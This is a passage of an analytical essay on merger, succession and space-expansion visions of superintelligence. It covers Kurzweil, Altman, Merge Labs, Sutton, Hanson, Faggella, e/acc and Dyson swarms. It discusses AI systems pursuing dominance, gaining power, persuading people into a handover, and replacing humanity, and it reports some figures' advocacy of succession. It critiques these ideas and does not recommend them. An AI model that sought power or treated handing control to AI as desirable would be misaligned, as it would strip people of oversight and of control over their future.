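Some recent evidence bears on the third step. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the company's plan for users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap whose magnetic coils use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and experimented on mice, but the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had by then put implants in roughly a dozen people. The 2030s have not begun, so the forecast can't yet be called false, but such a device would have to get from mice to healthy consumers within about thirteen years.

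The millionfold gain is a figure for computing power. A million is about twenty doublings, and the cloud may well have that much to spare by 2045, but a person can have access to computing power without thinking with it, as someone who rents a data centre does today. The fourth step therefore depends on how much of the cloud's computation a brain can use in its own thinking, and we can infer little about that from the growth of computing. If the gain did come, the original brain would supply only about a millionth of the resulting mind's computing power.

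The publisher's page for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* advertises that dozens of his predictions have come true. Judging his record would also require knowing how many predictions he made and how many were easy. Of his two central forecasts, the date for human-level AI looks fairly safe, but the date for linking people to the cloud does not. This is awkward for the merger account, which needs people to be connected by the time the machines pull ahead. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity. In Chalmers's example of machines that double their own speed, the whole process takes only four years if there are no physical limits. If something similar happened after 2029, superintelligence would exist before the technology to connect people to it.

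### Altman's argument from conflict

Kurzweil welcomes merger because he thinks it would enlarge human life. At the Subsense event, he said the point of humans is to "expand who we are". Altman recommends it for a more defensive reason. In his 2017 post, he assumes that superhuman AI will come unless people destroy themselves first. He argues that two species will conflict if they want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". If people lost, they would have been a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Merging would put people and machines on one team, so he calls it "probably our best-case scenario".

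Altman's argument assumes that AI will want to dominate. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives this some support, though not for machines with small, finite tasks. Altman also compares merger with only one alternative, when people could instead decline to build the rival species or build machines that don't want to dominate. He rejects the first option because he thinks scientific advances eventually happen if physics permits them. Yet he ends the post by calling for worldwide coordination on the merge, and if people can coordinate on that, they might also be able to coordinate on what to build.

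The weakest step in the merger account is the inference that joining with machines would prevent conflict with them. Suppose a woman has an implant that connects her to an AI system. If the system's goals conflict with hers, the implant doesn't change them. The conflict continues inside the hybrid, where the system has access to her brain and will probably win if it is far more capable than she is. If the system's goals don't conflict with hers, she didn't need the implant to avoid a conflict, although she may have other reasons to want it. Either way, the implant does not align the system with her. Uploading is a partial exception, because an uploaded person keeps her own goals and there need not be a second party. But she could still come into conflict with any other superintelligence that somebody builds, and so could everyone who did not upload.

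Perhaps joining could itself bring the goals of people and AI together. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks a merge would tie their interests to each other, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he has sat. A system that can read what its user wants from her brain should misunderstand her less often, and a system that needs her alive has a reason to protect her. These are real advantages, but knowing what somebody wants is different from caring about it. A device that writes to the brain as well as reading from it could also end a disagreement by changing what the user wants.

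Altman's experience illustrates the problem. He writes that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms and was becoming extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. If he is right that the merge had already begun by then, its early stage put him in conflict with the system he was merging with. His other example, becoming very close friends with a chatbot, leaves the person and the chatbot as separate as before. And although humans already belong to one species, they have never been a team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

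Altman has since written about the merge in milder terms. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 post, he wrote that the takeoff had started, that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that the merge happens slowly. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres considers this inconsistent with what Altman had said for years and sees it as an attempt to calm people who fear for their jobs.

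The inconsistency is smaller than Torres claims, since in 2017 Altman offered the merge as the way to avoid replacement. They disagree about whether an upload is an augmented person or a replacement for one. Torres thinks that beings with no bodies, who could copy memories to each other, would be a new species. That is a serious objection to uploading, but a much weaker one to a cap or an implant. Torres goes too far in adding that, by Altman's own account, the best case is that people will be enslaved and eliminated. Earlier in the same article, Altman predicted enslavement if people did *not* merge.

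### Keeping pace and staying in charge

A person might accept all these objections and still want a merger, because it might keep people from becoming irrelevant. Musk gives this reason for Neuralink, which he founded in 2016. He argues that people take in information quickly through their eyes but can send it out only by speaking, typing or moving a hand, which is extremely slow by a computer's standards. A person who wants to direct a superintelligent machine, or to think along with it, therefore needs more bandwidth, which an implant could supply.

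Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Musk planned to increase production of brain implants that year to help people keep pace with AI systems that might go awry. She adds that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until such a device can augment their intelligence.

So far, Neuralink has worked on restoring lost abilities. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for *LIFE* magazine, describes the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who used a computer with a stick in his mouth after an accident left him paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed electrode-covered threads into his motor cortex. The implant was meant to let him move a cursor by thinking about it. This matters a great deal to him, but it brings him towards what other people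 can do with a mouse, and Musk needs a device that takes people far beyond that. A faster connection would also not make anyone think faster. If someone needs ten seconds to consider a machine's proposal and two seconds to type an answer, a perfect interface would cut the exchange from twelve seconds to ten.

Buterin makes his case in "My techno-optimism", an essay from November 2023. Fortune (2023) describes it as a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, much of which Buterin endorses, although he wants more caution about AI. He advocates "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without trusting a central authority, and he includes brain-computer interfaces among them. Altman worried about a war between two species, whereas Buterin also worries about a friendly superintelligence that does everything for people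 and leaves them nothing to decide. ForkLog quotes him as wanting a future in which people are not "merely household animals".

Buterin thinks the safest powerful AI is one that gathers facts and makes suggestions while a person steers. But the person slows the system down, so a competitor who removes the person gains an advantage. A brain-computer interface could reduce the delay. According to FXStreet (2023), Buterin expects it to cut the time for a two-way exchange from seconds to milliseconds and so preserve some "meaningful agency" over the world. It would also reduce the mental effort of getting help from a computer.

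Buterin's argument is better than Altman's because it doesn't require the machine to stop having goals of its own, and it explains how competition pushes people out. But it has the same difficulty as Musk's, since the interface saves only the time people spend communicating, and competitors could still save the time people spend thinking. Buterin's later stages, biological improvement of the brain and then uploading, seem necessary to address this. He adds that uploading has a defensive benefit, because a person could make backups instead of having to protect one fragile body. It is less clear whether the early stages count as defensive, since a device connected to the brain gives an attacker something new to break into.

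Ball made his main case in early 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He expects everyone to soon have the equivalent of ten expert employees, then a hundred, then a thousand. This would produce so much invention and complexity that nobody could follow it, and he thinks augmentation is probably the only way to keep up. The alternative is to limit AI by force, which he argues would require worldwide surveillance, a global institution in charge of all data centres, or the destruction of those data centres.

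Ball's version of the merger is milder than the others. He thinks non-invasive devices may be enough, and sees early versions in headphones that remix the sounds around their wearer and headbands that detect fatigue from the brain's electrical activity. A system with access to such signals might one day draw on knowledge that people have but can't put into words. He even allows that a breakthrough in user interface design might be enough, just as writing changed how people think without surgery. If so, much of the merger account amounts to the claim that people will have better tools, which few would dispute. Ball admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep up with a superintelligence.

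Ball believes each person has the right to decide whether and how to merge, and he is deeply sceptical of early regulation. But he worries most that people may be unable to refuse, because those who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that markets alone will not protect people who opt out and that governments will eventually have to. The freedom to choose would then depend on the state, which merged people may control by that time.

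### Pearce's biological route

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) would have people do more of the improving themselves. He describes a feedback loop like Good's that runs in living bodies, in which people edit their own genes and then use their new abilities to make better edits. He distinguishes this from editing embryos, which would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years because each round takes a generation. Adults who edit themselves don't have to wait that long between rounds. Narrow AI would simulate the effect of an edit before they tried it, and implanted chips would supply formal knowledge. He expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

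He prefers this route because he thinks that digital computers are not conscious and that nobody knows how to make them conscious. If he is right, Kurzweil's cloud would add calculation to a person but no experience, and an uploaded person would have no experience at all. This is his main reason for insisting on a biological core, and it fails if he is wrong about computers.

One of Pearce's own examples shows why the loop may run slowly. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but seem to have become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the edit might add a variant of a second gene to dull the pain, but that variant could have side effects of its own. The number of interactions to check grows rapidly with each addition. Pearce concedes that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades, and expects enthusiasts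 to go ahead without them. He also acknowledges that developers can copy, test and debug a program in far less time. Biological enhancement might still be worth having despite these delays and risks, but it is a poor way to outpace software.

Pearce also raises a problem for the other accounts in this section. He considers present human nature the biggest underlying threat to the future of conscious life, and notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. On this view, an interface that gave people superhuman abilities without changing their motives would be about the most dangerous option. He wants to change the motives too, for instance by genetically raising people's capacity for empathy and happiness. Altman's "one team" would need some such change, which electrodes would not obviously provide.

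### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, a company based on the merger idea, launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. Sam Altman is a co-founder and sits on the board, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Two other founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, come from his identity-verification company, Tools for Humanity. The scientists are Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound-based interfaces.

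OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge Labs' long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI presents brain interfaces as the next in a series of more direct ways for people to tell computers what they want. It will work with the lab on AI models for scientific research, and it expects brain interfaces to need AI that can infer a user's intentions from weak and noisy signals. That is sensible engineering, but a machine would then be guessing what the person meant at exactly the point where Buterin wants the person in charge.

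Merge Labs' founders explained their technical plan in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and the most ambitious implants go just a few millimetres into the brain, because going deeper risks damage and scarring. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, covering almost the whole brain at a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre, but by itself it measures neurons' activity less precisely than an electrode beside them would. Merge Labs therefore wants to put proteins into neurons that make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

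Most of this doesn't exist in usable form. The company has not said how the proteins would reach the neurons. The most likely way is gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The lab will begin with medical trials and hopes eventually to sell to the general public. It says its work will take "decades rather than years". Blania, who thinks such a device matters as much as human-level AI, said that before founding the company he and his colleagues had asked every sort of scientist and concluded that nothing then in development would lead to what they wanted. The company has every reason to be optimistic, so these statements count heavily against Kurzweil's prediction of the 2030s. They also count against the hope that merger will arrive before superintelligence, if superintelligence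 is less than five years away.

### Fate and commercial interest

Many people who predict the merger say it will happen to everybody. In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told his audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone. "But eventually, you won't", he said (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). Torres quotes Kurzweil as warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

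The competition that worried Ball is a real mechanism behind this forecast. But it shows only that each person may have a reason to merge once others have, even if nearly everyone would prefer that nobody did. Athletes are in the same position with performance-enhancing drugs, and sports federations respond with bans that work imperfectly. A brain implant that needs surgery and a regulator's approval would be easier to restrict than most technologies, at least at first. The forecast may also help make itself true, since people who believe refusal is pointless won't ask for rules that would make it possible.

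Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) makes a related complaint, that writers treat the merge as both a contest and fate. It also questions their assumption that merging would leave ever more people and machines in existence. It uses science fiction, such as a Greg Egan story in which two lovers combine into a single digital entity, to suggest that people with the technology might instead fuse with one another, leaving fewer people. Fiction can't show that this is likely, but the possibility shows that Altman's post leaves unclear whether a "team" means billions of separate, well-connected people or one large mind formed from them.

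Some people who recommend merging stand to profit from it. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, and OpenAI, which he runs, sells the kind of AI that Merge Labs' devices would connect people to. An unnamed source told StrictlyVC that OpenAI invested the most in Merge Labs' funding round, which valued the company at $850 million. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors in the field expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Kurzweil called the smartphone a barrier between people and AI at an event for a company that hopes to sell a replacement for it. These financial interests don't refute either man's arguments, and both argued for merger years before these companies existed.

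Commercial interest matters more after the sale. Torres asks who will own the computers that uploaded minds run on, and predicts that the rich will keep the merge for themselves. That prediction is doubtful, because a company that makes a consumer product usually earns more by selling it widely, and Merge Labs says it wants as many users as possible. The question about ownership is harder to answer, and it applies to Kurzweil's cloud link as much as to uploads. If most of a person's thinking took place on rented computers, the owner could raise the price, change the software or end the service, which could leave the customer less able to think and therefore less able to object.

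## The succession account: machine descendants take over

In the merger account, people alive today gain a place among the superintelligent beings. Proponents of the succession account give up that prospect, and many don't consider it much of a loss, because they think of advanced machines as humanity's children and parents don't usually expect to run their children's affairs forever.

### Children by culture

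The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the account its best-known image in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He starts from inheritance. For most of the history of life, organisms passed on what worked only through their genes. Humans added culture, so a child now gets language, tools and science from other people and not from DNA. Culture still needs human brains to carry it, but Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Once such machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without any help from biology. People would enjoy the machines' labour for a while and then fade away, like aged parents. (Moravec also imagined a surgeon moving a mind into a machine piece by piece, so he left a door open to merger.)

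The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In his Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he writes that evolved things indulge even descendants that differ from them, but are wary of even similar rivals that live alongside them. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it, and DNA is just one way of doing that. A novelist whose book influences other novelists has descendants in this sense. So, technically, does someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles, though the effect soon ends. The descendants most worth indulging inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Hanson thinks advanced AIs will meet these criteria well because they are inheriting nearly all the human culture they can absorb.

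Readers of the post replied that people care about their children because of particular attachments and shared human traits, and that widening the definition of "descendant" to include software doesn't transfer that care to it. Hanson's test also creates a problem for him, because human children are descendants too, and an AI that pushed them aside would fail the requirement to do little harm to other descendants. The test therefore favours machines that leave room for people, which is much less than advocates of succession usually want.

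### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued for succession more directly than anyone else of his standing in AI. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI one day. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

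1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Richard Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable. He put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

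Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because he says power will pass to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". The second possibility includes the future Kurzweil hopes for, so someone could accept all four steps of the argument and still expect humans to merge with machines.

Comparisons between species, such as Bostrom's with gorillas, support the fourth step well, but comparisons among humans support it much less. The cleverest people do not generally rule, and they often work for those who do. Machines might differ from people by far more than people differ from one another, which would make the comparison between species the better guide, but this needs its own argument. The first step describes the world accurately today, but it may not remain true long enough for the argument to hold, because countries can restrict a technology without agreeing on much else.

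Sutton also sees reasons for optimism about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would mean they had succeeded. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without knowing how the copies work, as parents do when they have intelligent children without understanding intelligence. Designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and the beings they designed could design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud to bring about the change to designed entities. He says we can choose whether to see the machines as offspring or as strangers, though he is somewhat puzzled that anyone could choose something people feel so strongly about.

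Today's AI doesn't fit this description well, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of data and then have to study the models to find out how they work. That makes developers more like Sutton's parents than his designers.

Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them just because they were kin. When Sutton said that the present situation is "pretty bad" and so he was open to change, Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind to expect. Patel wanted people to give AI good values, as parents do with their children without planning their whole careers. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give.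 He agreed that people should try to make the future good, but added that any change should be voluntary.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, tries to define which machines would deserve to succeed humanity. He holds that the goal of advanced AI should be a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, not people, decide where life goes from here. The quotation comes from a Wired report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, about a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025 for about 100 guests. He says the successor must be conscious and capable of what he calls autopoiesis, meaning that it keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience. A machine that took over the world and then repeated one task forever would fail the second requirement, however intelligent it was.

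This makes Faggella more demanding than Sutton, and he doesn't welcome every takeover. His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), includes a segment on succession scenarios to avoid. Some guests on his podcast set other conditions. The title of the cosmologist Martin Rees's episode, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, suggests that his condition is machine consciousness. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees the heir as a whole civilisation rather than a single machine.

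Faggella's standard is hard to apply. It depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and people disagree about that even after long reflection. A system clever enough to qualify would probably also be clever enough to persuade people to prefer it, so their agreement would be poor evidence that it had the right traits. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness either. The handover is presumably permanent, so a mistake could not be corrected. A cautious person might therefore accept Faggella's definition and still conclude that no one should hand over anything for a very long time.

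### Growth and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) set almost no conditions. The movement's best-known figure posted under the name Beff Jezos. TFTC's *Beff Jezos, E/acc Movement, Physics, Computation & AGI* (2024) identifies him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In 2022, Jezos and the pseudonymous writer bayeslord published the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

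Jezos and bayeslord begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter rearranges itself in ways that draw more energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their view, life spreads because it does this. Intelligence and capitalism are part of the same process, because intelligence helps life find more energy and capitalism directs resources to the organisations that use them best. Jezos and bayeslord want people to speed the process up, which they call following the "will of the universe". They say they have no particular allegiance to biology, since most free energy lies beyond the solar system and they think intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach it. They also argue that human civilisation would never have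 appeared if every species in our ancestry had been scared of evolutionary forks.

Even if the physics is right, it doesn't single out machines, because a human civilisation that built enough power stations would also capture a great deal of free energy. Nor does it give anyone a reason to help machines take over. A commenter on the notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about how nitrogen returns to the soil, but that is no reason to leave the cancer untreated.

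Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument against central control. They argue that regulators work with crude models of a complicated world, while a market that tries many approaches at once can find ones no planner would have thought of. They support this with Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. But fitness in the theorem means reproductive success, so a population of machines could become very fit and still contain nothing that Faggella, or anyone else, would call worthy.

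### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of a succession, though he doesn't recommend it. He assumes that whole brain emulation arrives before other kinds of human-level AI, and uses standard economics and social science to work out what would follow. In his scenario, companies can copy emulated people, whom he calls "ems", as they copy other software.

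Cheap copying drives wages down. Suppose a human lawyer earns $100 an hour, and the computer and electricity for an emulated lawyer cost $2 an hour. Running another copy earns a profit of $98 an hour, so people add more copies. The extra lawyers compete for clients, and the price of legal work falls until it is close to $2. If computers then get cheaper and an emulated lawyer costs $1 an hour, wages fall again. Ordinary labour markets don't behave like this, because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and people in rich countries haven't responded to high wages by having more children.

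The process would continue even if most ems refused to take part. If 999 lawyers in 1,000 refused to be one of a million copies, copies of the thousandth could fill the whole market, which is why Hanson expects most ems to descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. A law or a cartel that limited copying could keep wages up, but it would have to be enforced everywhere clients could hire from.

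Cheap labour also makes growth much faster. At present, machines can multiply quickly but the people who work with them can't, and each additional machine is worth less when there is nobody to run it. In Hanson's world, factories can make workers too, by making the computers they run on. If the factories, power plants and computers could produce their own equivalent in a month, the economy would double every month and grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson expects a doubling time of weeks or months, partly because he extrapolates from earlier changes in the pace of growth.

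Ems can displace humans from paid work without attacking them, because biological humans can't live on $2 an hour. Humans can still own assets. If returns kept up with growth, $1,000 of shares in the em economy would be worth about $4 million after a year of monthly doublings. Hanson expects humans as a group to retire comfortably on their investments, while many individuals without savings depend on charity or the state.

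His order of events now looks doubtful, since language models already do paid work and nobody has emulated a human brain. His argument about wages does not depend on that order, however. It assumes only that software can fully replace a worker and costs little to copy. It does not apply while a necessary part of the job still requires a person.

### Will happen, can't be stopped, would be good

Writers on succession make three separate claims: that it will happen, that nobody can prevent it, and that it would be good. They often move from one to another without marking the change. In the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that one can see AI as a big step the universe was bound to take next, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely, proudly and as an adventure. Sutton gives no argument there for going from the forecast to the recommendation. Parekh (2026), in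 *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, defines a new Silicon Valley term, "handoverism", as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI, which puts a forecast and a recommendation in the same definition.

Forecasting succession requires showing that the machines are technically possible and that people have incentives to give them control. The wages Hanson describes are one such incentive. An OpenAI employee known as roon describes another in *Being Against Handoverism*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, where he says that organisations end up giving more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals, because the ones that do so succeed.

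It doesn't follow that nobody can prevent succession. A town may be certain to flood next spring because its council won't pay for a levee, but the flood is still preventable. Showing that succession is unpreventable would require ruling out every way of stopping it, including treaties, limits on large data centres and a change of public mood. Sutton's first step rules out only a single world authority. Mowshowitz's post shows that the question is unsettled even inside the AI companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants to use monitoring and well-behaved AIs to keep people in control, and Jan Leike of Anthropic disavows the idea that the laboratories silently agree on a handover. Mowshowitz doubts that they have a workable plan and argues that the only alternative no worse than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI, which he treats as something people could choose.

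Even if nobody could prevent succession, it might still be terrible. Calling it good requires a moral standard and some reason to think the actual successors would meet it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a large AI company who told her that he could see no future for humanity except rule by a superintelligence, and that people could no longer stop it. He called this "not my preferred outcome", although he preferred it to everyone dying. Faggella, by contrast, defines which successor would be good, but his definition leaves open whether anyone will build one.

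If some kind of succession is inevitable, as Sutton argues, the useful question is which kind will occur. He says the possibilities include bad outcomes, so people have more reason to worry about the machines' values than he usually acknowledges.

### The charge of favouring extinction

Torres calls these views "pro-extinctionist", by which Torres means the claim that humanity should go extinct by being replaced with some form of posthuman (Truthdig, *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*). The definition also covers the view of people who want to become posthumans themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes them from people who want autonomous machines to displace us "like an invasive species", but thinks both outcomes would end the human species.

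It is easy to bring this charge against some people in the industry. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the author David A. Price calls them the "cheerful apocalyptics". On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He had used the phrase "biological bootloader" in 2014, three years before Altman did, when he hoped that people were not merely that. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took the 2026 post to mean that machines should replace people. Musk didn't quite say that, since someone can count the spread of superintelligence as a success without wanting it to replace people. But a bootloader has no further job once the main system is running, so the readers' interpretation is somewhat understandable.

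The most common answer is that people will live on beside their successors. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it totally implausible, because people in a posthuman world would be useless and would use resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. The biophysicist Gregory Stock replies in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of humanity because we are so useful to it. That may be true for now, but the argument weakens as machines learn to maintain themselves, and in Hanson's economy a human worker costs far more than a copy. Hanson has a better answer, which is that ems would rely on law and property to deal with one another, and seizing the retired humans' assets would put those institutions at risk for a small gain. This argument holds as long as the humans' share is small, the law is the same for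 both, and no em finds a way to take from humans alone.

Torres's inference is also too quick. People support pensioners and maintain nature reserves even when they get no economic return, but they have also driven many species to extinction to make room for farmland. How the powerful treat those they don't need depends on what the powerful care about. Coexistence is therefore possible, but it requires successors that value human lives or institutions that constrain those successors, and proponents of coexistence seldom explain how to guarantee either.

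Torres also infers what people want from what would probably happen. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres counts Dario Amodei as an example because he writes hopefully about uploads and enhancement, while granting that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. If Torres is right about the consequences, Amodei is making a terrible mistake, but he could make it without favouring extinction. Faggella and Moravec are better examples, since they accept that humanity may fade out and think a good enough successor would justify it.

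Other people accept a successor only as a last resort. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on an AI safety forum, agrees that creating a worthy AI successor is worth attempting if human extinction is nearly inevitable. Its author objects to choosing such a successor over human descendants on the grounds that it would be "better", and would prefer our actual descendants even if they spread more slowly and had less total welfare. The post compares succession to a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet, which they may well run better. The author's preference for human descendants doesn't depend on whether such successors could count as a continuation of humanity.

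Sutton's condition that the change be voluntary would answer much of Torres's complaint if it could be met. But Sutton also says that succession will happen whatever people decide, because nobody can decide for everyone. If he is right, people who don't want succession can't refuse it unless the successors leave them somewhere to go on living as they are.

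## The expansion account: posthuman civilisation settles space

Nearly all the matter and energy that people and their posthuman successors might compete for is away from Earth, so successors who wanted to leave people somewhere to live would have plenty of room to do so. The expansion account also places most of civilisation's future beyond Earth.

Human bodies are poorly suited to interstellar travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, more than a hundred times faster than any spacecraft has flown, it would take over forty years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 25 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy. A crew would need air, food and shielding the whole way, and its descendants would have to remain willing to complete the journey. A machine could stay switched off until it arrived, then build what it needed from local rock, including copies of itself, so one successful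 arrival might be enough to settle a whole region. Uploaded people would have the same advantages as artificial minds, so the expansion account is compatible with either merger or succession.

### Collecting the Sun's energy

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so one second of the Sun's output would power present civilisation for some 600,000 years. Less than a billionth of that output falls on Earth. A civilisation could collect the rest by building a Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discussed the idea in 1960. The most practical version is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate mirrors and solar collectors, each in its own orbit. The collectors don't have to support each other, so they can be thin and made of ordinary materials. Their operators would have to keep them from colliding and tolerate some shading between them.

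A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would also block Earth's sunlight. Its builders could prevent this by leaving a gap, which would reduce the energy they collect by less than a billionth. Such a civilisation could keep people alive using a tiny share of its resources, but it would still have to want to do so.

SpaceX has already used the idea to explain its plans. When the company acquired Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026, it presented a proposed constellation of a million orbital data centres as a first step towards a civilisation that uses the Sun's full power. On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission approved the constellation, called Starmind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned against it, and the objections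 included the risk of collisions and of satellites that operators fail to dispose of. SpaceX promised to check satellites at low altitude before raising them. It also gives a more ordinary reason for the project, that it would ease the pressure data centres put on electricity and water supplies on Earth.

Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Even if each were a solid 75-metre square of solar panel, a million of them would catch only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's light. People would also have to build every satellite on Earth and launch it, whereas a real Dyson swarm would need collectors that help make more collectors.

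### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the best-known engineering case for large-scale settlement. It describes how a civilisation could use the energy of one star to send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they will be able to automate any task that can be performed. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so the first assumption implies that people will be able to build self-copying machines and AI. The second means that the size of a job is no obstacle, because machines can build more machines to do it.

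The plan begins with Mercury, which is close to the Sun and mostly metal. Automated machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space. A factory in space turns the material into solar collectors, which beam more power back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch into usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, that half the material is suitable for making collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and position.

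A simplified version of the calculation shows how fast this loop would grow. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collector can lift about 33 kilograms of material a second. If half the material lifted in five years becomes iron sheets half a millimetre thick, it makes about 670 square kilometres of new collector. The collector area therefore grows several hundredfold each round, and six five-year rounds are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, the process takes just over 31 years, and most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four.

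They point out that the exact figures hardly matter as long as the loop works. But if the machines couldn't make some essential part from what Mercury contains, somebody would have to ship it in, and the shipments would limit how fast the system could grow. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

The swarm would then power launchers such as coilguns, which use magnets to accelerate a probe, so it needs no fuel to set off. The probe carries a self-copying machine, or replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. In theory, a gram of diamond with two types of carbon atom as its ones and zeros could hold about all the world's data, plus scans of every brain in Britain, so data storage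 doesn't prevent a replicator from being this small. As an upper limit on weight, they use a more conservative design from 1980, which weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself.

Stopping is harder than starting, because the probe has to carry its own brakes. If v is the speed it must lose and u is the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light, then:

Launch mass ÷ payload mass = e^(artanh(v) ÷ u)

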